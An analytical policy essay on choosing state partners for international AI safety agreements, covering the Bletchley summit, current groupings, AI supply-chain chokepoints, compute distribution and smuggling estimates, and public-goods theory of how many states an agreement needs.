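# Which states to partner with in international AI safety agreements, and on which issues

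## What is being agreed, and by whom?

International agreements on AI safety are undertakings between governments to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence: misuse by criminals or armies, failures that spread across borders, and loss of human control over the systems. Governments have made them since 2023, mostly as declarations, official dialogues and networks of technical bodies. Some include nearly every state in the world, and one has only two members.

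A government that wants safer AI may need different partners for different issues. The state whose warning of a dangerous failure would be most useful may also be the last one that should learn how a leading model works. An ally with no AI industry may be a good partner for writing technical standards but make no difference to a limit on development.

### The Bletchley invitation

Britain faced this problem in autumn 2023, as it prepared to host the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The summit was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the government invited China. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, defended the invitation a week before the summit in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He acknowledged that some people wanted to exclude China, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least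 trying to engage all the leading AI powers. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had already argued, in remarks reported by HuffPost UK, that Britain could not protect its people from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Sunak's own party. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider and work with allies instead. In comments quoted by The Independent, she argued that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She added that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything it agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. She also called for consistency with the government's earlier decision to remove the Chinese firm Huawei from Britain's 5G phone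 network. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought engagement would only make Britain look weak.

Sunak decided whether to invite a state by asking if it could cause the harm or help to prevent it, while Truss asked if it would keep its promises. How much each test matters depends on what the guests are asked to sign. Sunak wanted the Bletchley summit to produce a first international statement on the nature of the risks, and a panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports the state of climate science to governments. A state that signs such a statement in bad faith gains little and takes nothing from the others. Attending the summit did not give China any of the privileged access to models that AI companies had given the British government. Truss's objection would have been much stronger if Sunak had proposed to share that access or to agree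 mutual limits on development.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, to the summit. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts 29 endorsers of the resulting Bletchley Declaration, including China and the United States. The two had not signed an international agreement together since a 2018 deal on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*. Their joint signing was a real diplomatic result, but it did not resolve Truss's doubt, because the declaration is a political commitment and gave China almost nothing that it could break. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre told the newspaper that the signing was very significant, but he still expected the two powers to cooperate only case by case.

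### The subjects of agreement

The cases fall into seven issue areas.

- Safety research is scientific work on why AI systems fail and how to make them behave as people intend. Some of its results are dual use, which means that they can also make a system more capable or more dangerous.
- Testing, or evaluation, is the structured trial of what a model can do or how it behaves. Governments that test together need access to the models, or at least to each other's methods and results.
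- Standards are common written specifications for testing, securing or reporting on AI systems. They allow a result from one country to count in another.
- Incident warning is notice from one government to others that an AI system has done serious harm, or is about to.
- Military use covers rules for AI in weapons and in the decisions of commanders.
- Limits on development are ceilings on what anyone may build, set for instance by a model's abilities or by the computing power that goes into training it. They call for verification: ways of checking that the other parties comply without relying on their word.
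- Protection of the supply chain means guarding chips, the machines that make them, raw materials and know-how against theft, smuggling and sudden loss of supply.

Agreements differ in what each partner must give up and in how many states must take part. A warning may embarrass a government, joint testing can expose a company's secrets, and a limit on development requires a state to forgo something that a rival might build anyway. Two governments can set up a warning channel by themselves, but a standard that only two countries follow is of little use to a company that sells in fifty.

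On military AI, states can group very differently from the usual camps. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57 endorsers of a call to action on responsible AI in the military domain, including the United States and China but not Russia, India or Israel.

Unlike the other issues, supply-chain protection has economic security as its declared purpose. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They pledged to reduce excessive dependencies and to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure (including ports, energy and computer networks) from "undue access, influence, or control". They also pledged to stop theft and smuggling, which matters for safety because a stolen model or a smuggled shipment of chips can end up with someone who is not bound by any agreement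 on testing or limits.

Governments sometimes combine several issue areas in one text. The Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, covers joint evaluation, common standards for reporting and early warning of serious incidents, according to the French presidency's account in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). A state that supports only part of such a text has to accept or reject all of it.

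### Who sits where at the end of 2026

| Grouping | Subject | Members |
|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the network of AI safety institutes) | Testing and the science behind it | Founding members, 2024: Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| US-China dialogue | Incident warning, ways of testing, misuse | China, United States |
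| Pax Silica | Protection of the supply chain | Argentina, Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Norway, Panama, Paraguay, Philippines (framework agreement still unsigned in mid-November), Portugal, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security | Testing, standards, incident warning | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway; ten AI companies |
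| G20 | Safety standards, under a British plan for 2027 | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States; African Union, European Union |
| UN scientific panel on AI and UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Assessment of the evidence; discussion of rules | Panel: 40 experts in a personal capacity. Dialogue: all 193 UN member states |
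| Council of Europe framework convention on AI | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signatories include Canada, European Union, Israel, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States |

Membership means something different in each of these. A signature on the Council of Europe convention does not bind a state until it ratifies. The US-China dialogue has so far run largely through direct contact between senior officials. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but it was not yet in operation by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's name for artificial intelligence since September 2026; in this usage it does not mean AI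 beyond human ability.)

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, includes several agreements with different signatories. Seven states founded it in December 2025. By August 2026, its declaration had 25 signatories and 35 countries had signed a separate, looser statement on access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature in June. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), only ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, although Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to follow within a week.

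It is unclear whether the Philippines has joined Pax Silica. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) counted it as a member in June, but in November *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) described it as still moving towards joining and due to sign the framework agreement before the end of the year. Canada is only an observer.

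Governments that took part in the meeting that produced the Paris Call did not necessarily sign it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names six governments as signatories. Japan, the United Kingdom, Sierra Leone and the United States are not among them, although the leaders of the first three and the US treasury secretary took part. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed, while Google and Meta did not. The text remains open, so the list may grow.

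Only three of these groupings include both the United States and China: their own dialogue, the G20 and the UN. None of the three requires either country to show the other its most advanced models. Finland, the Netherlands and Norway belong to the US supply-chain group and have also signed a Paris declaration that the United States has not, apparently seeing no contradiction between the two.

### Three ways to choose partners

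Those three states choose different partners for different issues, which may be called differentiated partnership. In *‘The Old Order is Not Coming Back’*, a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said that Canada was pursuing "variable geometry", or "different coalitions for different issues, based on values and interests" (Carney, 2026). This meant membership of the group of states that support Ukraine's defence, and buyers' clubs for critical minerals built around the G7. He said some coalitions would include the vast majority of nations. Not every partner had to share Canada's values, as his government had concluded strategic partnerships with China and Qatar days earlier.

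On AI, Carney was more selective. He said Canada was working with "like-minded democracies" so that it would not eventually be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud-computing companies. Here he treats AI as a single issue with one group of partners. Differentiated partnership extends his reasoning to the separate issues within AI, so the states that warn each other of incidents need not be the ones that share research or write standards.

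Canada's own conduct in 2026 moved in that direction. In February its AI minister met his Norwegian counterpart, and the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) affirmed a partnership based on democratic principles and human rights, which fits the Davos sentence exactly. In November Canada signed the Paris Call alongside Bahrain, which is ruled by its royal family and which few people would call a like-minded democracy. A shared form of government seems to have mattered less for a declaration on testing and incident warning.

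Carney was speaking for middle powers, states with economic, technical or diplomatic weight that are neither the United States nor China. But the United States also works with different partners on different issues. It signed the San Francisco Declaration, on the supply chain, with nine partners four days before Donald Trump was to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Bessent said the two governments would work out there how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

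Middle powers have less freedom to do this than Carney's speech might suggest. In *Carney's Remarkable Message to Middle Powers* (Besch, Feldstein and colleagues, 2026), Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment recommends small, flexible coalitions on issues including advanced technology. But he warns that most Western middle powers still depend on the United States for their security, and that northern and southern ones will often disagree about priorities. He expects solidarity between them to take years to build. His colleague Steve Feldstein adds that economic coercion works best against allies, since they have more to lose from a quarrel. A coalition of American allies that displeased Washington would be exposed to such coercion.

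One alternative is a single agreement open to every state. China has argued for openness since before Bletchley. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "exclusive groups", and Wu told the summit that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI. When the San Francisco Declaration appeared three years later, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed groupings in almost the same terms. China has nonetheless joined a two-party dialogue with the United States. The argument for openness is still a good one for states without advanced AI, which can seldom contribute enough to be invited to a smaller group and would be guaranteed a seat only in a universal body. Support for such a body extends beyond China's friends. In September 2026 Finland and Norway launched a declaration proposing a global regulator under the UN, and more than twenty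 countries signed it, including Germany, Canada and South Africa, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026).

But opening an agreement to every state does not bring in the states that matter most. The United States, China, India, Britain and France were all missing from the early signatories of that declaration, though some may have preferred to lead their own initiative; the British prime minister wanted to develop safety standards in the G20. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 58 countries, including China and India, agreed a statement on open and ethical AI, but Britain and the United States, which has the most advanced developers, refused to sign. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that the British government cited the national interest, and that the US vice president, J.D. Vance, warned against excessive regulation.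 In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the UN Security Council that states could get round this problem by keeping the membership wide and beginning with narrow promises that everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons.

The other alternative is a fixed bloc of allies that handles every subject together, which is roughly what Truss wanted in 2023. Scott and Pan (2026) develop the case in *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council brief for American readers. They urge Washington to go ahead with the "AI global alliance" provided for in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and to align export controls within it. The allies would also write safety standards together and share model test results and real-time information on risks. Governments that already share intelligence could use the same bloc to share findings they would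 not show a rival.

Scott and Pan acknowledge that the weak point is trust in the United States itself. Allies fear that Washington could switch off American AI systems to win a diplomatic dispute, and many are building up their own industries for that reason. Scott and Pan give less attention to the problem that a bloc meant partly to counter Chinese influence cannot also be the place where China warns of an accident or accepts a limit. They cite the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as a model of common purpose, but the 59 states that signed it in 1968 under American leadership included the Soviet Union, the rival whose weapons the American alliance existed to deter.

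## Which states have the capacity to build advanced AI?

A state's AI industrial capacity consists of the chips, chip-making equipment, data centres, power, developers and skilled people it has for building and running advanced AI. This capacity may allow a state to do up to four things: build frontier models, block others from building them, host the data centres where they run, and evaluate what they can do. The United States can do all four, but most other states can do only one or two.

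### From mine to model

The supply chain begins with minerals, where China is strongest. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of how concentrated each step of the chain is, found that China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in small amounts. China also produces 87% of silicon metal and 79% of tungsten. It refines a larger share of the minerals in batteries, magnets and power equipment than it mines. For example, the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73% of the world's cobalt, but China refines 79%.

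Chip factories need machines that print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Five firms hold 70% of the wider market for factory equipment. *AI Chip Supply Chain*, a map of the industry by the campaign group PauseAI, lists Tokyo Electron and Nikon of Japan and Applied Materials and KLA of the United States among the equipment makers.

Taiwan fabricates 92% of leading-edge logic chips, the processors that do the calculating. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, although a TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. TSMC also does about 90% of the advanced packaging. *AI Chip Components*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes this step, which joins several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory in a single unit. Three companies make the memory: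 SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

American companies dominate chip design. A single firm has about 86% of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, according to Akimitsu. Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI. The second figure is probably lower because the total includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

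The finished chips go into data centres. The United States had 5,427 of these in 2025, ten times as many as Germany, Britain or China, but such counts don't distinguish small server halls from giant campuses. Electrical power is a better measure of size. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) searched public records for data centres built for AI and found 13.8 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. From published plans, they expect 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 73% in the United States, 2.5 gigawatts in China and 1.4 in Britain. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because they could include only sites for which they found public evidence.

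Access to electricity may soon matter more than access to chips in deciding where companies build new data centres. New American power plants wait about five years to connect to the grid, according to Akimitsu. Developers have responded by generating electricity on site, mostly from gas, and Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply a fifth of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030. A country that can connect a large site quickly could attract these companies even if it makes no chips.

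The United States and China also have most of the developers. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. Akimitsu uses a different selection of models from the same Epoch database and puts China ahead, with 79 of 164 frontier models against 68 from the United States. Which of the two leads therefore depends on which models are included, but together they account for more than four-fifths of the models on either list.

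Skilled people are spread more widely. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. China leads in AI publications and citations.

### How concentrated is each step?

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. In high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, the largest firm has about 57% of the market. If the other two have 22% and 21%, the index is

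57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174,

which is the figure that Akimitsu reports. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, in this case 2.4. American authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Leading holder | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 |
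| Leading-edge logic fabrication | Taiwan | 92% | Not calculated |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms | 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Three firms together | 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three firms together | 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | Largest provider | 19% | About 1,150 |

These figures from Akimitsu, as of July 2026, show much less concentration among model providers than among the suppliers of chips and materials. The figure for model use is among the weakest, because it comes from OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests to many companies' models. Chinese models drew about 66% of the activity there in July, but that figure doesn't measure use through developers' own apps.

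The index also changes greatly when calculated by country instead of by firm. For organisations that produce frontier models, Akimitsu finds an index of about 490 by firm in 2025 and 5,539 by country in 2026, though the second figure is based on only 23 models. Using the shares above, the index for memory would rise from 4,174 by firm to about 6,600 by country, because two of the three suppliers are South Korean. The country figure is usually more useful to a government choosing partners, because a single export ban can stop every firm in a country at once.

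### Who can block whom?

A step in the supply chain is a chokepoint if so few firms or states control it that they can cut others off. Taiwan has one in fabrication and packaging, the Netherlands in lithography, South Korea in memory, and China in minerals. Japan has less exclusive control because its equipment makers have foreign competitors for at least some of their products, but a factory that has built its production around a Japanese machine cannot quickly replace it. The leading American developers depend on all five countries.

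The main danger with materials such as gallium is that supplies stop, while higher prices are only a small concern. Akimitsu shows this with a standard result in economics: when the price of an input rises by 1%, the cost of the product rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If a material makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by about 0.1%. Gallium's share is negligible, so American buyers could afford almost any price, but they cannot make the chip if nobody will sell them gallium. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

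How long a state can keep others out depends on how hard its product is to replace, which the index does not measure. Gallium scores almost as high as lithography but should be much easier to replace. It occurs in aluminium ore, and Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. According to a study that Akimitsu cites, existing ore streams could supply five times current output. China's control of gallium could therefore weaken within years if other governments paid for recovery plants. Rare-earth processing and tungsten would take longer to replace because the substitutes are poor, and ASML's machines have no second supplier.

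Congo's large share of the world's mined cobalt gives it little power over AI. Most of the metal goes to Chinese refineries, and more than half of the electric-vehicle battery market already uses a cobalt-free chemistry.

The United States has the most extensive means of blocking others, and China is the main target. According to Epoch AI, US export controls limit Huawei's most important ways of improving its chips, and without foreign memory its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors. However, IFP, a US think tank, calculated that one US licensing rule could allow exports of up to a million Nvidia chips to China, which would give Chinese developers about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in the same year. But China may not accept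 all the chips it is allowed to buy. It restricted imports of an earlier Nvidia chip after Washington lifted its own restrictions on that chip in July 2025.

### Where the chips ended up

Researchers have measured compute, the computing power used to train and run models, more carefully than any other part of AI industrial capacity. On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share was between 60% and 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduced Epoch's data.

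Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, so Epoch AI can use customs records to track them from there to other countries. It then adds data on domestic production to include the chips that China makes for itself. China received about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips.

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100, as Epoch AI does. The peak is a rated maximum, and actual performance also depends on the task and on how well the chips work together. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power on this measure, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that the rated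 speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their performance in practice.

Customs records also have gaps, because international product codes are too broad to separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, as World Trade Atlas points out. *Trade in AI-Related Products* had to use a language model to work out which of the more detailed American codes cover equipment for AI infrastructure. It also found that Mexico and Taiwan together make up about half of US trade in such products. Hardware may thus cross several borders before it is used, and each crossing is a chance to lose track of it.

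Some shipments are deliberately hidden. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all China's compute. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based the figure on evidence both of chips leaving the legal supply chain and of chips reaching buyers in China.

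On the export side, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations alleging that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted. It then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases to get a median estimate of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the volume each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is the share of diverted chips that have been detected, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

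CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier published a median estimate of around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, close to Epoch AI's figure for that year. Because Epoch AI modelled the Chinese side of its calculation on the CNAS work, this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

Smuggling greatly increases what China can build but barely changes the ranking of countries. Even the highest figure in Epoch's range is less than a tenth of the world total, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, using Epoch data on each designer's chip sales. The true total was probably higher, because Stanford's figures show growth of 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but only half a million in the fourth, which suggests that some of the sales data was not yet available.

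The total is also out of date. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

Other studies also put the American share at about two-thirds to three-quarters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75% of the performance of known AI clusters and China 15%, but some of its authors work at Epoch AI, so it is not a fully independent check. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds because coverage of China's computing infrastructure is limited. Xie and colleagues, who work mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, provide better confirmation.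 They compiled their own inventory of sites, measured power instead of chips, and also found two-thirds of the capacity in the United States.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location, in that a few companies hold most of the chips. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The similarity to the 72% located in the United States is a coincidence, since these companies also own chips abroad and other firms own chips in America.

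Most frontier developers also do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Chinese developers rent many of theirs abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 was in foreign data centres, particularly in Southeast Asia. For clusters suitable for training the most advanced models, it estimates the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. An estimate based on location counts these chips under Malaysia or its neighbours, although Chinese companies are using them.

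### States with one kind of capacity

The United States and China have most of the capacity to build frontier models, but China's case shows that this capacity does not rise in proportion to compute. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports an IFP estimate that American models are about six and a half months ahead. A 16-fold advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers are thought to close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The estimate comes from a market commentator's summary and should be treated with caution, but it would help explain how a country with a tenth of the compute produces so many competitive models.

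The Netherlands and Taiwan can block other states from building advanced AI but are not leading builders themselves. Stanford HAI reports no notable model from either in 2025. Canada and France each released one that year, but neither could do as much to slow a new chip industry as the Netherlands could by refusing to license exports of lithography machines.

Britain is strongest in evaluation. It had one notable model in 2025 and does not lead any step in the supply chain Akimitsu describes. But in 2026 its government and the United States jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that the model's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the latest American models, according to Heffernan. Evaluators need skilled people, some compute and access to the model. Access to Kimi K3 was easy because its developer had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained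 model. To evaluate a closed model, the British team would need the developer's consent or a law compelling the developer to give access.

Singapore also has the people for this work, with one of the highest numbers of AI researchers per head. Kenya is not a major producer of models or chips, but it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Membership alone does not show that a country can test a frontier model by itself.

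South Korea combines more of these capacities than most states. It produced five notable models in 2025, is home to two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and belongs to the network of institutes. Developers have proposed a data centre there with up to 3 gigawatts of power. Middle powers with fewer strengths have considered pooling them in joint AI projects.

### Who controls a data centre in the Gulf?

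The Gulf states offer land, energy and money for data centres, but have no comparable position in chips or frontier models. Their largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and several American companies are to help operate, according to Epoch AI's 2025 database. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the finished campus would have 20 million H100-equivalents, based on its planned power and a completion date of about 2030. That is more than Stanford HAI's count for the whole world at the end of 2025, so this one site could change the international distribution of compute by location. Hosting the campus would not by itself give the United Arab Emirates the power to build frontier AI on that scale.

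The campus includes Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as its owner and OpenAI as its user. An estimate by location would assign this compute to the Emirates, while an estimate by ownership would assign it to the United States. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans up to 500 megawatts of its own, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips. The owner and the location are both Saudi, and those two facts alone would suggest that Riyadh is in control.

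American law still applies to both projects through the chips. A rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies, including firms with Chinese parent companies, access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule treats a data centre as a possible violator if its operator will not answer questions about its customers. ChinaTalk adds that any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. A Gulf company that owns its building and chips can therefore still need US approval before it rents them to a large Chinese customer.

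This control is strongest before delivery. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain a licence, and those that fail to do so face restrictions on future exports. That is a serious threat to a company that wants to replace its hardware every few years, but it would not shut down machines already installed. The host government controls the site, the power supply and the courts that would hear a dispute. In an analysis published only a few days after the rule took effect, ChinaTalk also doubted that the Commerce Department would enforce it.

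The Emirates could give inspectors access to the site or cut off its electricity. The United States could refuse new chips, and OpenAI would decide what to train, within the laws of both countries. An AI agreement that required information about training would have to involve OpenAI or the American government, because an Emirati inspector could count the running chips without learning what they were doing. The Emirates would be a more useful partner for counting chips and preventing their resale.

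The Gulf's value as a host also depends on its security. After the war with Iran began in 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail global compute growth, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

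## How many states does an agreement need?

Few states can build frontier AI, but people in every state would benefit if it were safer, even if their own governments did nothing to help. The number of states an agreement needs depends on how their efforts combine. Sometimes one state can do enough for everyone, while in other cases the agreement can fail because a single state stays out.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

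Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others, as with a stable climate. A club good, such as a satellite network, also isn't used up, but its owners can exclude people. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) find that the protection from safer AI spreads across borders, much as the benefits of a stable climate do, but that states can keep many of the tools for making AI safer to themselves. For instance, test results that allies share only with each other are a club good.

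Public goods encourage free riding, which means enjoying a benefit without helping to provide it. Companies face the same temptation as states, because a developer pays for all of its safety measures but receives only part of the benefit. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups overcome this problem more easily than large ones. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from the good to supply it whatever the others did. The United States may gain that much from some safety research, because so many of the leading models are American. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may intensify the race between them.

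Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule the amount equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest. If three states contribute 1, 4 and 7, everyone gets 12 when contributions add up, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 7 under the best-shot rule. Cuts in carbon emissions add up, a sea wall around an island protects only as well as its lowest stretch, and one successful mission to deflect an asteroid would save everybody.

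Free riding should be rarest with weakest-link goods, because a state that does too little reduces its own benefit as much as anyone's, and most common with best-shot goods, where each state can wait for another to provide the good. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction in the laboratory with players who took turns contributing, and the results strongly confirmed it (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*).

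In *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applies the same distinctions to relations between states, with chapters on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. He adds two kinds of problem that are not about the amount of effort: mutual restraint, where states agree on what none of them should do, and coordination, where they agree to do something the same way, such as by adopting a common technical standard.

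### Where do the AI issues belong?

Most of the seven issue areas resemble one of these types, but none is a perfect match.

| Issue area | Closest type | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Best shot | A discovery protects people only if developers everywhere use it |
| Testing | Best shot for methods, club good for confidential results | One untested model may be the dangerous one |
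| Standards | Coordination | States may each prefer the standard that suits their own companies |
| Incident warning | Best shot, since one early report can alert everyone | The state where the incident happens may be the only one that knows |
| Military use | Mutual restraint | Restraint by some states may still reduce the danger if others refuse |
| Limits on development | Mutual restraint, with a weakest link among states able to build | Each cancelled project may reduce the danger a little, so efforts may add up |
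| Protection of the supply chain | Weakest link against theft and smuggling | New sources of supply add up, and members can keep the benefit to themselves |

The dispute over limits on development matters most because it affects how many states have to join. If one uncontrolled system anywhere could harm the whole world, a limit fails as soon as one capable state ignores it. If the danger grows with the number and speed of projects, an agreement among only some capable states would still be worth having. Nobody has settled this, and the answer may differ between risks. A stolen cyber weapon could do damage from a single country, while a race to cut corners on safety would probably ease if even one large competitor slowed down.

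Safety research is also hard to classify, because some results are dual use and, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some safety measures can only be used with advanced capabilities. A government may therefore treat the same result as a public good when it worries about accidents and as a military secret when it worries about rivals.

People who agree that AI safety is a global public good disagree about what the good consists of. In Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists called on states to treat it as one (Gardels, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). According to Blomquist and colleagues, the scientists mainly meant safety protocols and verification methods. The Manhattan Declaration, issued the same month, put scientific understanding of AI first, and a UN advisory body included poorer countries' capacity to develop AI. A state could support one of these aims and have little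 interest in the others.

### Why agreements stay small

Olson did not give a formal proof that cooperation works only in small groups. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, supplied one for goods that depend on the sum of efforts. In its simplest form, his model has N identical states. Each can act at a cost c to itself, and each state that acts gives a benefit b to every state, including itself. The costs and benefits satisfy

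b < c < Nb.

No state gains by acting alone, because b is less than c, but every state would gain if all of them acted, because Nb is more than c. For example, if N = 20, b = 2 and c = 5, and all twenty states act, each receives 20 × 2 = 40 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 35.

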